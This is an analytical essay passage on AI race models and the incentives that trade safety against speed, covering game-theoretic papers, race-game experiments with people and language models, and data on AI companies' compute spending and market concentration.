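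Companies can lower e, the enmity between them, without changing how they feel about each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by the winner to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, so that less depends on who wins. Suppose that e = 1, the winner gives away half the prize, and companies consider the donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The paper's formula then lowers the effective enmity to 0.625. For two companies with μ = 1 and public information, the risk of disaster falls from 67 percent to 49 percent. Each company's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28, despite the donation, because fewer races end in a disaster that leaves every company with nothing.

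Bova and colleagues propose that the pledge take effect only once every competitor has signed. They acknowledge that a company with that much money might be able to disrupt any legal proceedings to collect it.

The model can be put through the test for separating the fault of the technique from the fault of institutions. Assume, purely for illustration, that deep learning has μ = 1 and theory-led AI has μ = 2, and that strict rules reduce e from 1 to 0.5. With two teams and public information, the risks are:

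| | Weak rules (e = 1) | Strict rules (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (μ = 1) | 67 | 42 |
| Theory-led AI (μ = 2) | 42 | 23 |

Changing the technique removes 25 points of risk under weak rules and 19 under strict ones, so the two causes amplify each other slightly. Without information, the risk is 50 percent in the first cell and zero in the other three, so either changing the technique or tightening the rules is enough to remove it. These figures all depend on the invented values of μ. In the model, a technique can be dangerous in the way the pessimists describe, but someone still has to show that deep learning has the lower μ.

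### Which way scaling moves μ

One can reasonably argue that capability matters much more than recklessness in deep learning, because bought compute decides who wins. Suppose one company has so many chips that its rivals would need two years to match its next model, and that testing takes three months. A rival that skips its tests is still 21 months behind, so the leader can finish its own tests and still win. If so, the dependence on resources that the pessimists complain about protects against a race.

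However, μ describes how far apart the teams could be, while the leader's safety under public information depends on its actual lead. Companies that buy similar numbers of chips and train by similar recipes will probably end up close together. If complete safety would delay a team by 20 weeks and the leader is 4 weeks ahead, Δ is 0.2. At e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent, however high μ is. The measured gaps between developers determine which of these situations the AI industry is in.

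Bostrom (2017), a paper on openness in AI development, gives a reason to expect small gaps between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them can work near the state of the art. Bostrom thinks a single company or small group is more likely to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's compute. If so, a field driven by ideas would produce larger leads than one driven by compute, which supports the pessimists' case.

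Bostrom adds that in a close race, a team that spends six months finishing its control methods may lose the lead to a less careful team. But in his argument, shared algorithms make the race closer, and developers could choose not to publish their algorithms without changing the techniques they use. A large lead also helps only if the leading team wants to use it to work on safety, as with the small team in a basement.

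I don't think the spread in capability is the pessimists' best ground, though.

I'd look instead at what a team gains by skipping precautions. Deep learning lets a developer build a system without understanding it, which a developer working from a theory could not do. Suppose the strongest and weakest companies are at most a year apart in capability. If the precautions a company could skip take six months, μ is 2, and if they take two years, μ is 0.5. For two teams with e = 1 and no information, the risk is zero in the first case and 75 percent in the second.

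Rules can also change this half of the ratio. A law that bars the sale of untested models removes much of the time a company could save by skipping tests, which raises μ without any change of technique. Armstrong and colleagues didn't consider this. They thought the technology largely determines μ and that people can do little about it, except perhaps direct research towards approaches "where there is little return to risk-taking". That is advice to choose between paradigms, and it makes the pessimists' complaint precise. They don't say which approaches qualify.

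### Predictable progress

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have net performance $k_1$ and $k_2$ (capability minus safety), the first one wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

where the base e is the usual mathematical constant, unrelated to enmity. The quantity m is decisiveness, or how reliably better performance wins. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when m = 5 and a 99 percent chance when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the original model returns.

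Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly increases a developer's chance of winning. They expect decisiveness, m, to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and developers can see clearly how effort turns into success. Training a larger model along a known scaling law fits this description fairly well, so the reliability that attracts investors may also make the race more dangerous.

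Scaling laws also move developers out of the no-information case, the safest in the table. A company that can forecast its next model's loss no longer has the ignorance that Armstrong and colleagues saw in 2013, and it can learn something about its rivals from published test results. What developers know therefore depends partly on the technique, as well as on institutions. In the two-team example with μ = 2, moving from no information to public information raises the risk from zero to 42 percent.

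The evidence for decisiveness (m) is mostly illustrative. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass of uranium ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American programme then spent more on speed relative to safety. But the United States was also at war by then, which could explain the hurry without a higher m. Developers may also be able to predict a model's loss without being able to predict who will win. If customers barely notice a small difference between models, m is low in the market even if every training run goes to plan.

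Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy is safer. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information was safer than private information until m reached about 6, and more dangerous above that. When luck matters, a developer that learns how far behind it is tends to stop cutting corners.

### The price of compute

All these models hand each team its capability at the start. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have developers buy it. Each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance p and safety s:

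$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Each developer devotes an amount of compute $X_p$ to performance and $X_s$ to safety. A and B set how productive that compute is, while α and β set how quickly the results grow with it. The key parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety, s, is the odds of not causing a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is s/(1 + s). A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance.

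Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\, X_s^{\alpha} X_p^{-\theta\beta}.$$

If compute gets cheaper and a developer buys k times as much for both purposes, s is multiplied by $k^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$, so safety rises if the exponent is positive and falls if it is negative. Jensen and colleagues found that, when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

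For example, when α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. At θ = 1.5, doubling both kinds of spending cuts the odds of safety by 16 percent, and at θ = 0.5 it raises them by 19 percent. This calculation doesn't prove the result, because developers can also change how they divide their compute. Jensen and colleagues checked the result by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values.

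The falling price of computation, on which Sutton's argument rests, therefore makes a race more dangerous only if safety gets harder quickly enough as systems improve. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates with size, but note that far less research exists on how safety scales than on how performance does. OpenAI's finding that o1-preview resisted misuse better than an older model also suggests a low θ, at least for that kind of safety. Soares's argument implies a high θ for the problem of directing an AI smarter than its makers, so θ may not have a single value.

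Prices can also differ between developers. Jensen and colleagues found that giving one developer cheap enough compute drives the risk of disaster towards zero, because its rivals can't compete and it can spend freely on safety. But a smaller discount can do harm. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary, safety is lower when competitors are evenly matched, and a small advantage can be especially bad because laggards may give up safety to catch up.

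In this model, the surest way to end the race is to concentrate AI further, which is awkward for pessimists who object both to the race and to the concentration of AI in a few companies. But this result holds only if the prize has a fixed size. A company that wanted powerful AI sooner even without rivals would keep spending on performance. The model also leaves out whatever else a monopoly might do with its position.

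A large lead doesn't always reduce the danger either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models rivalry between states. In the model, the shared risk can fall when the laggard catches up, provided the states are highly adversarial. A desperate laggard may deploy something dangerous because it has no other way to compete.

Giving the more careful developer a discount can backfire. Its rival may respond by taking more risks, which the careful developer would not do if the rival received the discount. Jensen and colleagues found that supporting the careful developer is reliably better only when the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. In a summary, Jensen concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably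 work much better.

### What such models leave out

When Armstrong and colleagues published their model in a journal in 2016, they said its lessons depended on the results holding in more realistic models. Several of their simplifications matter for AI companies.

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice several companies release powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions affect the risk too. If both teams' precautions count equally, the risk in the first worked example rises from 50 to 75 percent, because each team bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

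Other omissions probably make the models overstate the danger. A reckless team faces no penalty except the risk of disaster, because the models leave out lawsuits, regulators and customers who might leave. Jensen and colleagues can represent some of this with a negative θ, as for self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. Teams also choose only once, so they can't build trust or punish a rival that breaks an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms choose their speed at every date, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives each player the option of a moratorium.

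Emery-Xu and colleagues list further gaps in their model. In the model, states can't choose whether to enter the race, what to reveal or whether to spy, and they all agree on how decisive the race is. In reality, a state that believes its rival expects a decisive race may cut corners even if it doesn't expect one itself. Exaggerated claims about rapid, certain progress could therefore raise the risk even if the technology didn't change.

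For the pessimists, the original model's most important omission is uncertainty about how well precautions work. A team that picks s = 0.8 gets exactly an 80 percent chance of success, and any team willing to go slower can always reach complete safety. Developers who don't understand what they have trained can't choose s in this way. A company that believed it had reached s = 1 when the true figure was 0.5 would cause a disaster half the time even if it had no rivals, and neither a smaller n nor a lower e would help.

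## Models from 2026 of competing laboratories, and experiments with race games

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns nothing about safety by taking longer. Gan (2026) adds this kind of learning in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's model follows competing companies through a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

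### Speed and safety draw on the same chips

Each company divides its compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. The three shares add up to one, and total compute doubles every six months whatever the company does. Capability F runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and grows at the rate

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

K is the company's compute and x is the share it gives to capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of that research, which rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models help build their successors. The exponent ε measures the returns to research compute. Gan sets it at 0.5, so a company needs four times the research compute to advance twice as fast.

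Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which a catastrophe strikes, is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

The first term in the brackets is the danger of using a system of that capability, and the second is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Both fall as safety knowledge, S, grows. A year of safety research at the baseline level adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. A company that slows down is exposed to danger for more months but knows more when it reaches each stage, so delay reduces the total risk only if the added knowledge lowers the risk by more than the longer exposure raises it.

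Gan takes the main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that example, three companies at full speed finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and a strict safety regime would lower the chance to about 40 percent. These figures are scenario judgements rather than measurements. Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

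### Why the companies hurry

In the model, a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. Otherwise, every company keeps an ordinary business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership, worth half the industry's total value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5.

Suppose one of three racing companies considers arriving a month later. If all three did so, the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates added up over the takeoff) would fall by 0.083, or 8.3 percent in Gan's units. But only a third of the hazard comes from this company's own systems, so its delay alone would lower the hazard by about 2.75 percent. The company would lose 0.25 percent because profits arrive later, and 2.5 percent because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. These losses equal the gain, so the company stays at its present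 speed.

In symbols, racing companies stop slowing down where

$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

V is the reduction in hazard per month of delay when every company delays, N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage of a month's head start, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The right-hand side is 8.3 percent with Gan's figures. A rule that sets the same research share for every company delays them all together, so none falls behind and each benefits from the whole reduction in hazard. The companies' joint profits are then highest where V equals r, which is only 0.25 percent.

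Racing companies put half their compute into capability research and complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule allows them only 0.06 percent, which lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. That share still allows substantial research later on, because compute doubles more than eleven times in 69 months. By the end, 0.06 percent of a company's compute is more than all the compute it had at the start.

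Companies that race take more risk than they would under the common rule because they compete for a prize and because each counts only its own part of a shared hazard. The share of the extra risk due to the contest depends on which of these two causes Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If companies first come to count the whole hazard from their own research, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, that average is 44 percent, which makes the contest the smaller of the two causes.

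Gan assumes the racing speed. The model starts from companies that give half their compute to capability research, and Gan then chooses the value of κ that would make them want to do so. The exercise shows how strong the contest would have to be for AI companies to race at that speed, but it can't show that they do race, or how fast.

The fit also fails in two plausible cases. If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies settle on a 50 percent research share. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so hurrying through it reduces the risk more. The AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for its length range from 9 to 18 months. The fit also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because impatience and the shared hazard then push companies past the assumed speed even without a contest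 between them. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives catastrophe a 5 to 10 percent chance, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

### Changing the technology and changing the rules

Some quantities in the model describe the technology, and others describe the market or the law. The table shows what happens when one of these quantities changes and the companies adjust.

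| Kind of change | Change | Research share (%) | Takeoff (months) | Catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Three racing companies | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Technical | Safety research 25% more productive | 61 | 17 | 66 |
| Technical | Safety research twice as productive | 95 | 15 | 44 |
| Technical | Takeoff takes 36 months at a 50% research share | 33 | 39 | 66 |
| Institutional | Two companies | 11 | 28 | 53 |
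| Institutional | Four companies | 95 | 15 | 81 |
| Institutional | Prize or head start worth half as much | 8 | 29 | 49 |
| Institutional | Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 8 | 30 | 47 |
| Institutional | Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

When safety research improves, companies go faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If the research becomes 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe falls to 66 percent, rather than the 63 percent it would reach if companies kept to their old speed. Gan makes a similar point about the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its own speed.

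In Gan's model, slower growth of compute, whose growth the pessimists stress, would surprisingly lead companies to devote more of it to capability research. If compute doubled every 20 months instead of every six, and half of it still went to that research, the takeoff would last about 25 months and the chance of catastrophe would drop to 69 percent. But another month of delay would then reduce the hazard by only 5.9 percent, less than the 8.3 percent that racing companies require. They would therefore move compute from customers to research until research used 95 percent of it, the model's limit. This would shorten the takeoff to about 19 months and raise the chance of catastrophe to 79 percent. Gan reports results for slower compute growth only with the strength of the contest refitted, so these figures come from solving the paper's equations with everything else unchanged.

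How much time a company gains or loses by changing its research share depends on ε, the returns to research compute. With ε at 0.5, cutting the share from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival by about 4 months. If the full-speed takeoff still takes 18 months, the same cut delays arrival by under 3 months when ε is 0.25 and by more than 5 months when ε is 1.

This partly supports the pessimists' case, but in most rows of the table the rules matter far more than the technology. That result depends on the technical assumption that time makes AI safer. If safety knowledge didn't accumulate, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure, and neither racing companies nor companies under a common rule would slow down at all. Gan infers the rate of learning from the AI Futures Project's figure of 40 percent, treating it as the result of a 12-month pause. Someone who shares Soares's view of how little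 researchers understand would probably reject that figure. But if learning were just a quarter slower, the chance of catastrophe under the common rule would still be only about 7 percent, though the takeoff would last around seven years.

The model also leaves out the pessimists' argument about capital. In the model, compute grows for free and companies earn nothing from the customers they serve during the takeoff, which is why they give up those customers so readily. A real company that needs investors and revenue to buy its next chips might hurry for reasons the model omits, or it might protect its customers and so spend less on research than the model predicts.

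### More companies, more danger?

In Gan's model, the reduction in hazard that companies require before accepting a month's delay rises from 5.0 percent with two companies to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. It rises because each newcomer is another rival to take the prize from, and because each company's share of the hazard shrinks. A single company would move at the pace of the common rule. Gan holds the industry's hazard at a given research share constant as companies join. If each company instead brings its own fixed hazard, research shares can fall as the field grows, but the total risk still rises from one company to five in every case Gan computed.

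Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the same conclusion with a different model. In Gan's model every new company has its own compute, while in theirs more firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Splitting the pool shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk goes up. They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms still race. In a summary published by the school where two of the economists work (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

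The effect of extra resources also depends on the critical number of firms. Giving every firm more always brings AGI closer, but it makes the outcome safer when there are few firms, because they spend part of the extra on safety, and more dangerous when there are more firms than the critical number. Jensen and colleagues found a similar reversal in the effect of cheaper compute, but theirs depended on a technical factor, how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises, while in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it depends on the structure of the market. Nobody has combined the two in one model, so it is unclear which would dominate.

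Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, cast doubt on the simple link between the number of competitors and the danger. In their game, two firms advance the technology until they decide to stop for good, and each sees at once when the other stops. Advancing raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that ends profits for both. Eventually the risk becomes so high that a firm would stop even if its rival had already stopped. The firms never advance beyond that point in equilibrium, because if one stops there, the other will see it and stop too, so neither has anything to fear from stopping first.

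The argument extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see this and stop in turn. A race among many firms therefore doesn't have to be endless if they can all observe one another. The stopping point may still move as more firms join, since a crowded market can change what each firm gains from advancing. Even with only two firms, competition takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

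### Publishing everything, or going first

In Gan's model, the race disappears if every company publishes its capability findings at once, because no company can get ahead. Each company's research also moves a frontier that they all share, so none can advance alone while putting the others at risk. The companies then slow to the pace that a common rule would set, even without such a rule.

Armstrong and colleagues' model and Bostrom's argument about openness seem to support the opposite conclusion, since shared algorithms bring competitors closer together and close races are dangerous. But this danger depends on a lead still being possible. A company that can gain a few weeks by withholding something is more tempted to do so when it is level with its rivals. Gan accepts that real publication falls short of the ideal, because companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals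 can also read the findings.

One company acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies in Gan's model cuts its research share to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three.

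UChicago Harris sounds more hopeful about this, reporting that competitors should slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment to caution. Gan's equations suggest when they would. Starting from equal companies, the rivals of a company that slows down slightly will follow it only if

$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

where Π is the prize and B is the value of each company's ordinary business. With two companies the right-hand side is zero, so any prize will do. With four, the prize has to be more than eight times as valuable as a company's ordinary business, and if it is smaller the rivals speed up. Setting an example is therefore a better strategy in a field of two than in a field of four or five.

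### When rivals hold back without a rule

The companies in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't reward a rival for restraint or respond when it races ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, lets two firms change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm advances. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits, even if both have paused.

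In an example with invented numbers, the firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 4 percent if both keep pace with safety, and the firms discount future profits at 12 percent a year. Pacing forever is then worth 1/(0.12 − 0.04), or 12.5 times current annual profit. If racing adds a constant 2 percent yearly risk of disaster, racing forever is worth 1/(0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10), or 25 times current annual profit. At a 6 percent risk the two are equal, and at 12 percent racing is worth only about 7 times. So firms that care only about profit may still want to slow down together if the danger to their own business is large enough.

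Firms that want to slow down together may still fail to, because each may gain more by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At high risk, only pacing is stable. Under pacing, the lagging firm races to catch up, while the leader goes a chosen distance above the threshold and waits for its rival or the safety work to arrive.

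Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing. But racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can move, so safety research alone doesn't guarantee restraint.

Hidden capability makes pacing harder to sustain. In one version of the model, a firm's progress stays secret, and brings neither profit nor danger, until it deploys the system after a fixed delay. A firm that stops pacing can gain up to a month's lead before its rival can respond if the delay is a month, and up to a year's lead if it is a year. A pessimist could fairly say that deep learning makes hiding easier, because a finished model is a file that a company can use internally before outsiders know about it, but how long it stays hidden depends on what the company has to disclose.

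Openness doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms may learn late that a rival has stopped, and each may suspect that the other will never stop. If the news arrives too slowly, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome. But faster news can tempt a firm to keep going and let its rival stop first, because the firm will soon know whether the rival has stopped. At middling levels of trust, improving monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, and only much better monitoring restores it. When trust is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

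Whether greater danger restrains the racers is disputed. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy, because it falls on winners and losers alike. In a simplified version of the argument, let p be the chance that deployment causes a catastrophe of cost D, and let W be the value of being first. A player that deploys can expect $(1-p)W - pD$. If it waits and its rival deploys an equally dangerous system, it can expect $-pD$. The difference is $(1-p)W$, which doesn't depend on D, so raising D makes both players worse off without giving either a reason to wait.

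The cancellation works only if the rival will deploy regardless. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can expect its rival to respond, so holding back lowers the risk. Tan accepts that cooperation can be stable before a race begins and applies the result only to races already under way. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether companies treat their rivals' speed as fixed, which depends as much on the people involved as on the equilibrium.

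### People in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play online in pairs as competing technology companies. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's current choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points per round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

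From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But the winner could lose everything, and the probability of this depended on how often they had played unsafe. The maximum, for a winner who had always played unsafe, was 10, 60 and 90 percent in the three treatments.

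The incentive to play unsafe is very strong even in the 90 percent treatment. Two players who are safe for nine rounds each earn 59 points, including half the prize. If one of them plays unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, but with a 10 percent risk of losing everything, so the expected payoff is about 99 points.

Neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions was confirmed. People played unsafe about equally often in the 60 and 90 percent treatments, and their taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their play. Unsafe choices were common in both treatments and in the 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added later.

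The finding in the title comes from a post hoc analysis of the data. Players were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 percent. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. When the player had just played unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimated effect of a lead was slightly positive. The evidence that people copy unsafe play is therefore stronger than the evidence that falling behind leads them to play unsafe.

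The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to take risks. Only a winner, or a player who tied for first, could suffer the setback, so a player who was going to lose anyway risked nothing by playing unsafe. That isn't true of companies whose systems can harm everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they tested private rather than shared risk, and that they can't establish from their data that one player's move caused the next.

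They also simulated a population whose members imitate successful strategies. At a 10 percent maximum risk, the most successful strategy was always to play unsafe. At 60 percent, it was to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent, to start safe and then copy. But the simulation matched the players' behavior best when payoffs had very little influence on which strategies spread, so it is weak evidence that people were responding to the race's incentives.

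### Language models in the same game

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models, in races of two to five players. Software kept the score and hid each choice until every player had moved. Before interpreting the models' choices, the team tested whether the models understood the game by asking them to recall the rules, reconstruct the position after a series of moves and work out expected payoffs.

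Some models recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating what a choice was worth. Their choices also changed when the team supplied the correct arithmetic or relabelled the answers, although the game stayed the same. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond quite differently to risk, an opponent's last move and their own position. Pham and colleagues describe the models' strategies as more extreme and less varied than people's.

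The larger races don't settle the argument about fragmentation. Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily as the number of players went from three to five, and the effect of being behind varied with the model and the character it was prompted to adopt. The team calls these findings exploratory and limits them to the models and prompts it tested. They provide little evidence about how company leaders would behave, but they suggest caution about using language models as stand-ins for people in studies of AI races.

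Both experiments vary the risk, and the one with language models also varies the number of rivals, but neither varies how AI is built. An unsafe choice always gains a player half a step, and players always know the risk they are taking. To test the pessimists' claim, an experiment would have to vary how much a player gains from an unsafe choice, or hide from some players how dangerous their own systems are. It could also let players buy steps with money from investors who want a return.

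## Data on compute, money and the number of leading developers

AI companies buy progress with investors' money, which no experiment has yet let players do. Three of these companies have recently published accounts in order to sell shares, and the accounts help to test the pessimists' claim about capital. The claim is that money buys progress, and that progress therefore concentrates in the few companies that can raise enough money.

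### What a training run costs

Most developers keep the compute behind their best models secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. If they know the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D, they can use the approximation

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make the prediction and about four more to calculate the adjustments. For Gopher, which DeepMind trained on 300 billion tokens, this formula gives $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about an eighth less than DeepMind's own figure. When a company doesn't disclose a model's size, outsiders multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of that speed that training usually achieves. Several of these numbers may be guesses, so an estimate for one recent model can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

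The trend is more reliable because growth is so large that errors of this size barely affect it. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán (2024) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks what goes into AI development, found that the training compute of leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024.

Training costs have grown more slowly, since each dollar has bought more computing over time. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that they had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a plausible range of roughly two to three. Their main method spreads the price of the chips over their working life, counts the part each training run uses up, and adds the cost of energy. By this method, GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train. They calculated that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027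 if the trend continued.

A newcomer would need far more money than these figures. Buying the chips costs ten to a hundred times as much as the share of their cost charged to one run. Developers also pay for many experiments and failed attempts before the final run. Epoch AI examined the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took up a minority of their spending on research compute. It had earlier found the same for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

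### What the companies spend

In February 2026, Epoch AI compared the expenses of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai and found that all three spent most of their money on compute. The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, came from their share prospectuses. For Anthropic, Epoch had to rely on press reports of the company's projections, and it called the result somewhat speculative.

In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic reported spending $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Epoch's earlier estimate was close on compute but too low on the total.

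| | Total expenses ($ million) | Compute ($ million) | Compute share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025, Epoch's estimate | 9,700 | 6,800 | 70 |
| Anthropic, 2025, prospectus | 12,650 | 7,330 | 58 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 314 | 180 | 57 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 312 | 192 | 62 |

With the correction, the three shares are very similar, even though Anthropic spends many times as much as the others. OpenAI hasn't published accounts, but the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a leaked OpenAI statement for 2025 with costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, though some of that money may have paid for things other than compute.

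Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch calculates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Compute has become a smaller share of Anthropic's spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, which implies costs of about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $8.95 billion, or 53 percent, of those costs, compared with about 71 percent in the first half of 2025 by the same calculation. The share fell partly because spending on sales and marketing, which includes fees to the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models, grew sixteenfold.

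### How much goes into the next model

Serving paying customers cost Anthropic $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, or 27 percent of its compute bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A year earlier the share was 44 percent.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, concludes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in that half-year went elsewhere, up from at least 62 percent in 2025. These figures overstate research spending because they include free users and the company's own use of its models. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. Some of that is safety research, which the accounts don't list separately.

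The split of compute between research and customers is partly a choice. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as a single pool and that customers have wanted more than it could supply. Gan infers that the company values using compute for research more than the revenue it would earn by selling that compute to customers. This is fairly good evidence for the pessimists' first idea, since a company that can't meet demand would be foolish to hold back so much compute unless it expected the research to be worthwhile. It isn't evidence of whether the benefit comes from larger training runs or from the experiments through which researchers find better methods.

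Other companies have divided their compute differently. Gan cites estimates by Epoch that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Deep learning evidently doesn't require developers to spend a fixed share of their compute on research and development.

### Who can afford it

Epoch AI estimates that five very large technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The data don't cover every owner and are weaker before 2023, so some of the rise could be due to missing data.

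In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected AI capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extrapolated the trend to $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch AI's February projection for the first quarter was within 1 percent of the actual figure, $156.1 billion. Some of the money goes to data-centre leases, power contracts and maintenance, so these totals overstate what the companies spend on chips. Bengio and colleagues describe such plans as a bet that computing power will remain important.

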